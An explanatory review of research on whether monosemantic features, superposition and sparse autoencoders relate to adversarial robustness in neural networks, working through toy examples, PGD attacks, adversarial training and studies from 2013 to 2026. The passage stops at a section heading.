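# Does feature monosemanticity improve adversarial robustness in neural networks?

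## The question and its terms

Researchers usually want feature monosemanticity to help them understand neural networks, and adversarial robustness to make networks secure. A monosemantic feature stands for one concept, so a person inspecting the network can tell what it means when the feature is active. An adversarially robust network gives the same answer when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to the input, such as shifting every pixel of a photograph by an amount no viewer would notice. Several research groups have asked whether a network whose features become monosemantic also becomes adversarially robust.

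One would naturally expect monosemantic features to make a network more robust. People can explain many of their judgements, and faint changes to a picture rarely fool them. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives human decisions as an example of interpretability and robustness occurring together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older suggestion that the two could be aspects of the same property. The expectation also has a geometric basis, because if a network stores two concepts in overlapping form, an attacker can change how it reads one by pushing on the other. Removing the overlap therefore seems to make attacks harder. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes furthest, proposing that such overlap may be a major or even the primary cause of adversarial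 examples.

The human example is weak evidence, because one kind of system having both properties does not show that either produces the other. The geometric argument does describe a mechanism, but it concerns overlap, which is not quite the same as units having several meanings.

Three claims often appear together in this literature: that readable features make a network harder to attack, that training a network to resist attacks makes its features more readable, and that readability and robustness both result from reduced overlap between features. Evidence for one claim need not support the others. For example, even if robust training yields readable features, making features readable by another method may not make the network robust.

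### Features, neurons and superposition

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in that space, assuming that the further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists counterexamples to this assumption, including features that occupy curved regions rather than straight lines.

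The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three options: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last and admit that it is slightly circular. The choice matters here because an image classifier may rely on a faint pattern that predicts the label on clean data, means nothing to a person, and reverses under a small perturbation. The literature calls this a non-robust feature, but the second definition would not count it as a feature.

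A neuron is one axis of the activation space in a layer where the axes have a special role. They do when the network applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), to each coordinate separately. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference: an unwanted change in one feature's reading when another feature is active. Write *f*ᵢ for the strength of feature *i* and *w*ᵢ for its direction, of length one. The activation vector is *h* = Σ *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, and projecting it onto the direction of feature *j* gives

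*w*ⱼ · *h* = *f*ⱼ + Σ *f*ᵢ (*w*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ), summing over all *i* other than *j*.

The first term is the feature's own strength. Everything after it is interference.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three features in two dimensions. They place three arrows on a flat page at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two directions is −½. If the features are fur, wheels and water, and only fur is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers all three feature values exactly from two numbers. If all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, *h* is zero, and no decoder can tell the picture from an empty one. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning few occur together.

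Adding 0.4 each of wheels and water to fur at strength 1 lowers the fur reading from 1 to 0.6. The readings for wheels and water are both −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the additions show up only as a lower fur reading. With three perpendicular directions, which would take a third dimension, fur would still read 1. Rearranging the three directions on the page can't avoid the problem. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* on the total squared overlap of *d* unit-length directions in *m* dimensions, and the 120-degree star already meets it.

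### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In a real network nobody hands the researcher the feature directions. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds the activations of a layer from a few active elements of a large learned dictionary. Given activations *h*, an encoder produces a code *z* with many more entries than *h*, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation *ĥ*:

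*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder matrices, and *b* and *c* are biases. Each column of *D* is one dictionary element, a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of *z* measures how strongly it is active. Details vary, and Bereska and colleagues, for instance, drop *c* and set *E* to the transpose of *D*, so that the same direction is used both to detect a feature and to reconstruct it.

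Good reconstruction alone would not make the code readable, because a large dictionary can rebuild activations in endless ways using many elements at once. So the training loss also puts a price on activity:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖₂² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of *z* times a constant *λ* that the researcher tunes. L1 is a substitute for L0, the number of nonzero entries, which changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient for training. However, for a single dictionary element of unit length and a feature of true strength *f*, minimising (*f* − *z*)² + *λz* gives *z* = *f* − *λ*/2, so the code understates any feature that the penalty doesn't set to zero.

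The alternative is to fix the number of active elements outright. A TopK encoder keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero,

*z* = TopK(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *b*),

and trains on the reconstruction error alone. The rule goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) revived it for language models, on the grounds that it sets L0 directly, avoids the shrinkage and gives better reconstructions at equal sparsity. Some versions apply a ReLU first, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does for a vision model, in which case fewer than *k* elements may be active.

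### What an attack is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model gets it wrong even though its true label has not changed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) write the changed input as *x* + *δ*, where *x* is the original and the size of *δ* is at most *ε*. The attack succeeds if the classifier's output changes or, in a targeted attack, becomes a particular wrong class. With photographs, researchers assume that a small *ε* does not change the true label. In artificial tasks they can check, and Stevinson and colleagues do so by recomputing the correct answer after each attack.

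The budget *ε* limits the size of *δ*, which depends on the norm used to measure it. In the L2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *δ*, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. In the L∞ norm, the size is the largest entry in absolute value, so every pixel can change by up to *ε* at once. The same *ε* therefore allows different changes under the two norms. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard CIFAR datasets, has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255 of the brightness range, a common L∞ budget, the change has an L2 size of about 1.74.

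The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the model's loss on the correct label *y* changes with each input value, takes a step that raises the loss, and returns to the permitted region if the step has overshot. For the L∞ norm one step reads

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) ),

where *α* is the step size and Π moves any value that has strayed more than *ε* from the original back to the limit. For the L2 norm the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and Π pulls the result back to within distance *ε* of the original. Stevinson and colleagues run 50 steps of size *ε*/4 with five restarts, which is a fairly typical effort.

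Adversarial training builds the attack into learning. At each step the trainer attacks the current model, then updates the weights on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. Formally the aim is to find weights *θ* that minimise the average, over the training data, of the worst loss within the budget:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ],

with PGD standing in for the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network.

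Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack can make it look higher than it should. Some defences also inflate it through gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but distorts the gradients that PGD needs to find them. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Gradient masking is a practical concern here because several of the methods in this area involve sparse or clipped activations, whose gradients are zero over large regions.

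### Four properties under one name

"Monosemantic" can refer to any of four things, and a network may have one without the others.

In the literal sense, a monosemantic neuron is one with a single meaning. Zhang and colleagues measure this by semantic consistency, the share of images activating a given unit that belong to the most frequent class among them. The score is easy to compute but crude, because it treats classes as concepts. A unit that responded perfectly to wheels would score poorly because it would fire for cars, lorries and bicycles.

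Whether a network has little superposition depends on the angles between its feature directions, not on how those directions line up with neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that lie on the two axes of a plane. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. Barez and colleagues also warn that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and cite work in which such neurons arise even though the features do not outnumber the neurons. The geometric argument for robustness concerns interference, so it gives no reason to expect that realigning such rotated features with the neurons would stop an attack.

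Superposition can be measured directly only when the true features are known. In toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data, researchers measure it as features per dimension, the sum of squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions. For real networks, Bereska and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to estimate the number of effective features. They calculate each dictionary element's share of the total activation, compute the entropy of those shares, and exponentiate it. Their measure of superposition is this estimate divided by the number of neurons, so errors in the SAE also affect the measure.

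Activations are sparse when few neurons are active on any one input. A neuron can be inactive most of the time and still respond to two unrelated concepts. Sparse neurons are easily confused with sparse features, which are features that rarely occur and tend to make neurons less monosemantic. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, networks given features that often occurred together represented the most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. Superposition appeared when the features became rare.

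Producing a readable SAE description of a network does not change the network's weights. The network gives the same outputs on every input, attacked or clean, so its robust accuracy does not change either. There is a different system to test only when someone feeds the SAE's code or its reconstruction back into the computation, or trains a new classifier on the code. The description may also be less informative about the network than it seems. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

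### Five meanings of robustness

"Robustness" is just as elastic. The papers use it for at least five things:

- Resistance to attack, where an adversary looks for the worst change within the budget.
- Tolerance of random noise, such as Gaussian noise added to the pixels. Nobody aims it, and that makes a large difference. For a score that depends linearly on *n* input values, a random change typically moves it about √*n* times less than the worst change of the same L2 size, which for a CIFAR picture is a factor of 55.
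- Tolerance of label noise, where some of the labels in the training data are wrong. The test inputs are clean.
- Tolerance of distribution shift, where the test data come from a different source, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to deal with drawings.
- Resistance to overfitting in fine-tuning, where a model that continues training on a small dataset should still do well on new examples. For chat models this can include keeping the safety behaviour they had learned earlier.

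Whether monosemanticity improves robustness therefore depends on which of the four properties and which of the five meanings of robustness one means, and the best-known results concern different pairs. Gorton and Lewis study superposition and adversarial attacks. Zhang and colleagues compare ordinary features with SAE codes and with features from a training method that forbids negative activations, and they test the last four meanings of robustness. Their main experiments include no adversarial attack, but they conclude that monosemantic features have "a general sense of robustness", which extends the finding to adversarial robustness.

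## Why interpretable features and robustness can come apart

Zhang and colleagues draw a conclusion about robustness in general from their tests. That step needs an argument, because it is easy to construct cases in which a network has readable features or resistance to attack without the other. The examples below use invented numbers. They show that monosemantic features do not guarantee robustness, but not how often trained networks behave this way.

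### Rotating the neurons

Take a layer with two neurons and no nonlinear function, so that its activations *h* go straight into the next layer's weights *W*. One neuron responds to fur and the other to wheels. Now multiply *h* by a matrix *Q* that rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and replace *W* with *WQ*ᵀ. Fur at strength 1 used to give the activations (1, 0) and now gives (0.71, 0.71). Wheels used to give (0, 1) and now give (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts. But *Q*ᵀ undoes *Q*, so the next layer computes

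*WQ*ᵀ · *Qh* = *Wh*,

exactly as before. Every input gets the same output, attacked inputs included. The gradients with respect to the input are also the same, so PGD takes the same steps and finds the same adversarial examples. Run in reverse, the construction turns two mixed neurons into two monosemantic ones and adds no robustness at all.

Elhage and colleagues use the same manoeuvre, with any invertible matrix *M* in place of the rotation, to explain why single axes have no special status in some layers. One of their examples is the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each block adds its output. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, rotates the residual stream and absorbs the inverse rotation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged. LayerNorm would prevent this because it subtracts the mean of the activations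 and so singles out one direction. *SliceGPT* therefore first rewrites it as RMSNorm, which only rescales the vector.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how rotation affects the interpretability of units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They count a unit as a detector for a concept if the image regions where it is most active overlap enough with regions that people have labelled with that concept. When they applied a random rotation *Q* to the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less. A network that undid the rotation with *Q*ᵀ before the next layer would classify every image as AlexNet does. Bau and colleagues ran no attacks, but the two networks must have the same robust accuracy because they compute the same function.

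Earlier work had left it unclear whether single neurons would do better than random directions. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", had reported that the images that most strongly activate a random direction look as coherent as those for a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, whereas Bau and colleagues counted matches with labelled concepts.

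Rotating the activations before a ReLU and rotating them back afterward changes the result. Suppose *h* = (1, −1), which the ReLU alone turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate *h* by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Choosing different weights for the next layer doesn't fix this. The vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) both become (1, 0) under a plain ReLU, but with the rotation first, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No linear map can send both of those to (1, 0), because one is a multiple of the other.

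Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, that the only invertible matrices that can pass through a ReLU in this way are those that reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive factor. Neither operation mixes two meanings in one neuron. They also tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

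Both situations occur in a transformer. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the residual stream can be rotated freely: a block's input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinear function, and its output weights restore it afterwards. The construction in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) only reorders the neurons inside the block, which come directly after the elementwise function.

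The rotation argument is weaker in practice than it might seem, because layers that can be rotated freely tend not to have especially readable neurons. Godfrey and colleagues repeated Bau and colleagues' rotation test on two image networks, using layers with no activation function at their output, and found that random rotations did not reduce the share of readable units. Training had not given the neurons in those layers any special alignment that a rotation could destroy.

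Rotation also leaves interference unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues prove, for their linear model, that two networks whose features differ only by a rotation have the same optimal attack directions. The argument therefore shows that neurons can become more readable without a change in robustness, but it has no bearing on the hypothesis that interference causes vulnerability. Elhage and colleagues' more general *M* complicates that hypothesis, because a matrix that is not a rotation can tilt two perpendicular directions towards each other while *M*⁻¹ in the next layer cancels the effect. The overlap between two directions therefore matters only in relation to the next layer's weights. But an invertible matrix cannot give a layer more independent directions than it has dimensions.

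### Describing a network without changing it

An SAE that only reads activations doesn't change the network's robustness, because the network never uses the SAE's sparse code. Someone may use the SAE to find a problem and then fix it, for example by retraining a classifier that depends on a watermark, but any gain in robustness then comes from the retraining.

An SAE itself can change a model's robustness only if the model computes from the SAE's output, for example when the reconstruction *ĥ* replaces the activations *h* as input to the later layers. If the reconstruction were perfect on both clean and attacked inputs, the later layers would receive the same input as before and robust accuracy would not change. Any improvement must therefore come from reconstruction error. Replacing *h* with *ĥ* can help if the SAE fails to reconstruct most of the attacker's change. It can hurt if the SAE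 also loses information the classifier needs, or if a small change to *h* switches one dictionary element off and another on, moving *ĥ* further than *h* moved. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how faithfully it reconstructs activations, and a more faithful SAE leaves less room for it to help or hurt robustness.

The other way is to train a new classifier on the code. Szegedy and colleagues did an early version of this in 2013 with handwritten digits. Their sparse autoencoder compressed the 784 pixels of each image into 400 units, unlike the large dictionaries that researchers now train on a network's activations. With a simple classifier on top, it misclassified 1.9% of clean test digits, compared with 1.5% to 1.6% for two ordinary networks with two hidden layers.

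Szegedy and colleagues then searched for the smallest change that would make each model fail on every training image, and they reduced every model to 0% accuracy. For the two ordinary networks, the average change was 0.058 and 0.065, measured as the root mean square over pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. For the classifier on the sparse code it was 0.086, about a third to a half larger. Sparsity may not explain the difference, because a linear classifier on raw pixels with fairly strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) required a change of 0.1, though it also misclassified 9.4% of clean digits.

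The same experiment shows why robustness tests must attack the new system directly. Adversarial examples made for the two ordinary networks fooled the sparse-code classifier in under 3% of cases, while examples made for that classifier fooled it every time. A researcher who tested the SAE version only on examples made for the original network could easily overstate its robustness.

### A monosemantic model that fails

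The next illustration gives a model everything that monosemanticity asks for. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the input has two features. Feature *x*₁ is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Feature *x*₂ is +0.05 or −0.05 and always has the label's sign. Think of *x*₁ as a bold outline and *x*₂ as a faint tint, in photographs where the object itself settles the right answer, so that changing the tint does not change the true label. Each feature has its own neuron, the two directions are perpendicular, and nothing is in superposition. The model answers with the sign of

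*x*₁ + 40 · *x*₂.

On clean data the tint contributes 2*y* and the outline contributes *y* or −*y*. The total is 3*y* or *y*, so the model is 100% accurate. If an attacker moves *x*₂ by 0.1 against the label, the tint contributes −2*y*, the total becomes −*y* or −3*y*, and every answer is wrong. A model that used only the sign of *x*₁ would be right 90% of the time. An attacker limited to changes of 0.1 could not lower that accuracy, because flipping an answer requires moving *x*₁ by more than 1.

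Different weights or a better network would not make the accurate model robust. Moving *x*₂ by 0.1 turns a clean input of one class into a clean input of the other, for example (1, 0.05) into (1, −0.05). Any classifier that is right on all clean inputs is therefore wrong on all the attacked ones. This weakness comes from the data and the requirement of perfect accuracy, so rearranging the internal features cannot remove it.

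Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyse a more natural version. Their inputs have one strong feature that matches the label *y* (+1 or −1) with probability *p*, and *d* weak features, each normally distributed with mean *ηy* and variance 1. If *η* is 3/√*d*, the average of the weak features predicts the label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, *η* is 0.03, so an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can reverse all their means. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if an attacker can shift each feature by 2*η* or more, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* has robust accuracy of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

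They also show that when the faint features are slightly stronger, a linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained in the ordinary way has above 99% accuracy on clean data and below 1% under attack. If it is trained on worst-case inputs instead, its accuracy is *p* on both. The features are the same in both cases, and only the weights the classifier puts on them differ.

A feature can be meaningful to people and still be fragile. A tint is easy to name, but *x*₂ is fragile because it is small compared with the attacker's budget. Many non-robust features in photographs, which the experiments of 2018 to 2022 examined, are faint statistical patterns that a person would never call concepts. It is fair to object that a model relying on those patterns is not monosemantic in the sense that matters. If we count a feature as a concept only when it is too large for an attacker to reverse, monosemanticity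 does imply more robustness, but mostly because we have put robustness into the definition.

Stevinson and colleagues place more weight on representation. In their account, the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on whether its direction interferes with the directions that determine the answer. Their toy task supports this. With as many dimensions as classes, the features became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. However, the features in that task define the label, which is the class with the most evidence in the input, so any change large enough to alter the model's answer also altered the correct one. In the two-feature example, the tint only accompanies the label, so an attacker can reverse it without changing the correct answer. I think much of the disagreement about interference depends on whether real image classification is more like the toy task or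 the two-feature example.

A model can be fragile without a hidden layer in which features could overlap. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, a single weighted sum of pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of the digits. When they changed every pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%, though people can still read the digits. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that fully connected networks with random weights, which have not yet learned any features, also have adversarial examples.

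### Noise and attacks

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum *w* · *x* of *D* input values, and someone adds a change *δ* of L2 size *ε*. The score moves by *w* · *δ*. An attacker points *δ* along *w* and gets the largest possible movement:

attack: *ε* · ‖*w*‖

A random *δ* points in no particular direction. On average its squared length is spread evenly over *D* perpendicular directions, and *w* is only one of them. The typical movement is therefore

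random noise: about *ε* · ‖*w*‖ / √*D*.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attack is about 388 times as effective as noise of the same size. To see how large that gap is, suppose the nearest decision boundary lies at distance 1 from a picture whose values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads the change evenly needs to alter each value by only 0.0026, less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. Random noise would typically have to change each value by about 1, the entire brightness range. (Real pixels can't go beyond that range, so the noise figure is notional.)

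The calculation is also a good approximation for some deep networks, even though they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the √*D* relation for linear classifiers and extend it to any classifier whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the data. They also predict that an attacker who can search only a random subspace of *m* dimensions needs a change about √(*D*/*m*) times the size of the worst-case change. Their measurements on four trained image classifiers came within about 10% of this factor, even when the subspace had only 1% of the dimensions. In that case, the attacker needs a change only ten times the worst-case size.

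Linear reasoning has limits here because a ReLU network is only piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a step in the direction of a gradient attack crosses more of the linear pieces than a step in a random direction. So 388 indicates the scale of the gap, but the gap in a particular network may differ.

On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues' attacks made two ordinary networks fail on every image, with average sizes of only 0.058 and 0.065. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4% to 5% of images. Training on random noise also did little for adversarial robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Versions trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while an adversarially trained version misclassified 17.9%.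 They used a one-step attack, which is weaker than PGD, so the last figure may overstate the benefit of adversarial training.

In a purely linear model, moving the decision boundary twice as far away doubles both tolerance of noise and resistance to attack. With a threshold, as in an SAE, the two need not rise together. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, for example, a dictionary element might become active only when the activations have moved at least 0.1 along its direction. A random change of size 1 moves them about 0.03 along that direction, so the threshold removes the effect more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can produce a change of the same size along the direction itself still gets 0.9 past the threshold. The SAE's code would look extremely stable in a noise test but offer little protection against this attack. The noise results for monosemantic features from 2024 and early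 2025 therefore cannot replace adversarial tests.

### What would have to hold

A rough bound puts these points together. Suppose a model reads feature *j* along its direction *w*ⱼ, gives it weight *a*ⱼ, and adds up the results. Suppose also that an attacker with budget *ε* can change the strength of feature *i* by at most *c*ᵢ*ε*. Then the score can move by at most

*ε* · Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ| · Σᵢ |*w*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ| · *c*ᵢ.

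Monosemantic features can lower this number only if the model computes with them. Naming the directions without changing the model, or rotating them together with the weights applied to them, changes no term. The features must also interfere less, so that the terms with *i* ≠ *j* shrink. If those terms vanish, the number becomes *ε* · Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ|*c*ⱼ, which is small only if the features with large weights are hard for an attacker to move. The two-feature example has no interference, but the sum is still 1 + 40 = 41. The score is always within 3 of zero, so an attacker who may change both features needs a budget of only about 0.073 to flip every answer.

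Stevinson and colleagues point out that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, so how much robustness a network gains from less interference between features depends on its other weaknesses. If the easiest weakness to exploit is a faint feature with a large weight, removing the interference won't increase the size of the change an attack needs.

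## 2018 to 2022: robust training, readable features and sparse defences

Adversarial training pushes a network towards features that an attacker cannot easily change. In 2018, researchers noticed that it also made networks easier for people to interpret, and many later experiments have found the same effect. Also around 2018, others tried to get robustness from sparse activations instead. The best-known of these defences failed within about a year, and how it failed matters for judging later claims that sparse or monosemantic features make a network safer.

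### Gradients that people can read

The first evidence came from displaying the gradient of the loss as an image, which is possible because it has one value for each pixel. Tsipras and colleagues did this for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet, only scaling and clipping the values for display. The gradients looked like noise after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they followed edges and other parts of the object that a viewer would also pick out.

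Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradient much further than an attack would. For CIFAR-10, they moved the pictures by an L2 distance of 4.7, fifteen times the training budget of 0.314. The ordinary network's pictures turned into noisy copies of the originals, while the robust network's pictures began to look like members of another class. They explain this by saying that people ignore brightness changes as small as the training budget, so a network that has learned to ignore them too has fewer chances to rely on patterns that people cannot see. They call the experiments exploratory and judged the pictures by eye.

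In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put some weight on pixels that barely correlate with the label, and adversarial training removed those weights. Ordinary training, which uses no attacks, also produced a robust classifier when it was given only the pixels that correlate well with the label. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. At least in this simple case, robustness depended on which features the classifier used, and adversarial training was only one way of choosing them.

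### Representations that turn back into pictures

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied hidden activations instead of gradients. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet and on a version with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They trained the robust networks to withstand L2 changes of size 3. On the nine-class version, the ordinary network scored 98.0% on clean images and 4.7% under attack, while the robust one scored 92.4% and 81.9%. On full ImageNet, robust training lowered clean accuracy more, from 76.1% to 57.9%, and raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.2%.

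Write *R*(*x*) for the activations of the last hidden layer, which a linear classifier turns into the answer. Engstrom's group took two unrelated pictures *x*₁ and *x*₂ and looked for the change *δ* that minimises

‖*R*(*x*₁ + *δ*) − *R*(*x*₂)‖₂.

A change to *x*₁ too small to notice could make the ordinary network represent it almost exactly as it represented *x*₂. With the robust network, the changed image came to resemble *x*₂. This also happened when the search started from random noise, and when *x*₂ belonged to a class that the network had never seen in training. Engstrom and colleagues could closely match the robust network's activations only when they allowed *δ* to be far larger than the training budget of 3.

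They also changed pictures to raise one coordinate of *R*(*x*) at a time. This was the closest anyone in these years came to asking whether robust training makes single neurons monosemantic. In the robust network, raising a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern whatever picture they started from, and they gave some of these patterns labels such as "stripes" and "red limbs". The patterns from the ordinary network meant nothing to a viewer.

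This test is partly circular. It measures whether an optimiser has to draw something recognisable to activate a neuron. In a robust network, small meaningless changes hardly move the activations, so the optimiser largely has to make recognisable ones. To that extent, the pictures only show that the network is robust, and we learn nothing new about its neurons from them. Engstrom and colleagues avoid this problem with another check, which found that the unmodified test images that most strongly activate a neuron show the same concept as the optimised picture. But they give only examples and don't count how many neurons respond to just one concept. A neuron whose strongest images all show stripes may also respond more weakly to something else.

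### Fragile patterns that predict the label

If robust networks use features that people recognise, what do ordinary networks use? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they use real but fragile regularities in the data. Their definition of a feature is the broadest one available, any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

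E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* > 0,

and robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed change:

E[ min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* > 0.

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but adversarial perturbations can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network from relying on such features.

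To show that photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them. For each training picture, they took a different, randomly chosen picture and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented it like the original. They gave the altered picture the original's label. The features that the robust network used therefore still predicted the label, while other features came from the random picture and predicted nothing. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test images and substantially robust, though its training included no adversarial examples. When they built the dataset with an ordinary network instead, the new network had good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness.

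In their second, better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues added a small perturbation to every picture in the training set to make an ordinary network misclassify it, then labelled the picture with the wrong class. For example, a dog perturbed to be classified as a cat was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unmodified pictures with correct labels. When they picked the wrong labels at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for normal training data and 10% for guessing. On a simplified ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training data.

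In a stricter version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned only the visible shapes would label every real dog a cat and get almost nothing right. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that help classify normal pictures.

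Ilyas and colleagues report two qualifications from other researchers. Gabriel Goh found that faint robust cues had leaked into the randomly labelled dataset and could account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule answers that objection, because under it robust cues lead to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network could learn nothing useful from them, so some adversarial examples are quirks of a particular network. Standard attacks seem to produce mostly examples that a new network can learn from, which fits the fact that these examples often fool several networks.

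Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on patterns people cannot recognise, an explanation that mentions only recognisable concepts leaves out part of what the network does. An explanation of such a network therefore cannot be both faithful and easy to read. Making the description more readable does not help, because the difficulty lies in what the network has learned. Anyone working with sparse autoencoders should take this problem seriously.

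### Readable gradients without hidden features

Ilyas and colleagues also work out a case in which robust training provably makes gradients more meaningful. Inputs of the two classes come from two bell-shaped clouds with means *μ* and −*μ* and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹*μ*. Robust training leaves the means as they are and replaces Σ with

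Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/*λ*)*I* + √( (1/*λ*)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where *λ* gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. If *λ* is infinite, this is just Σ.

For example, suppose the input has two values with variances 1 and 0.01, and *μ* is (1, 0.1). Both values are equally informative, since each mean lies one standard deviation from zero, but a change one tenth as large is enough to move the second value from one class's mean to the other's. The ordinary classifier gives the two values weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient is 79 degrees from the line joining the two class means, so moving an input along the gradient hardly makes it look like the other class. With *λ* at 10, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.73, and the angle shrinks to 35 degrees.

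This classifier has no hidden layer, so it has no neurons that could be polysemantic and no features that could overlap. Robust training still makes its gradient easier to interpret, by reducing the weight on the fragile value. Robust training can therefore make gradients more readable without reducing interference. Reduced interference may contribute in deep networks, but readable gradients in a robust network are not evidence that it did.

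### Testing the reverse direction

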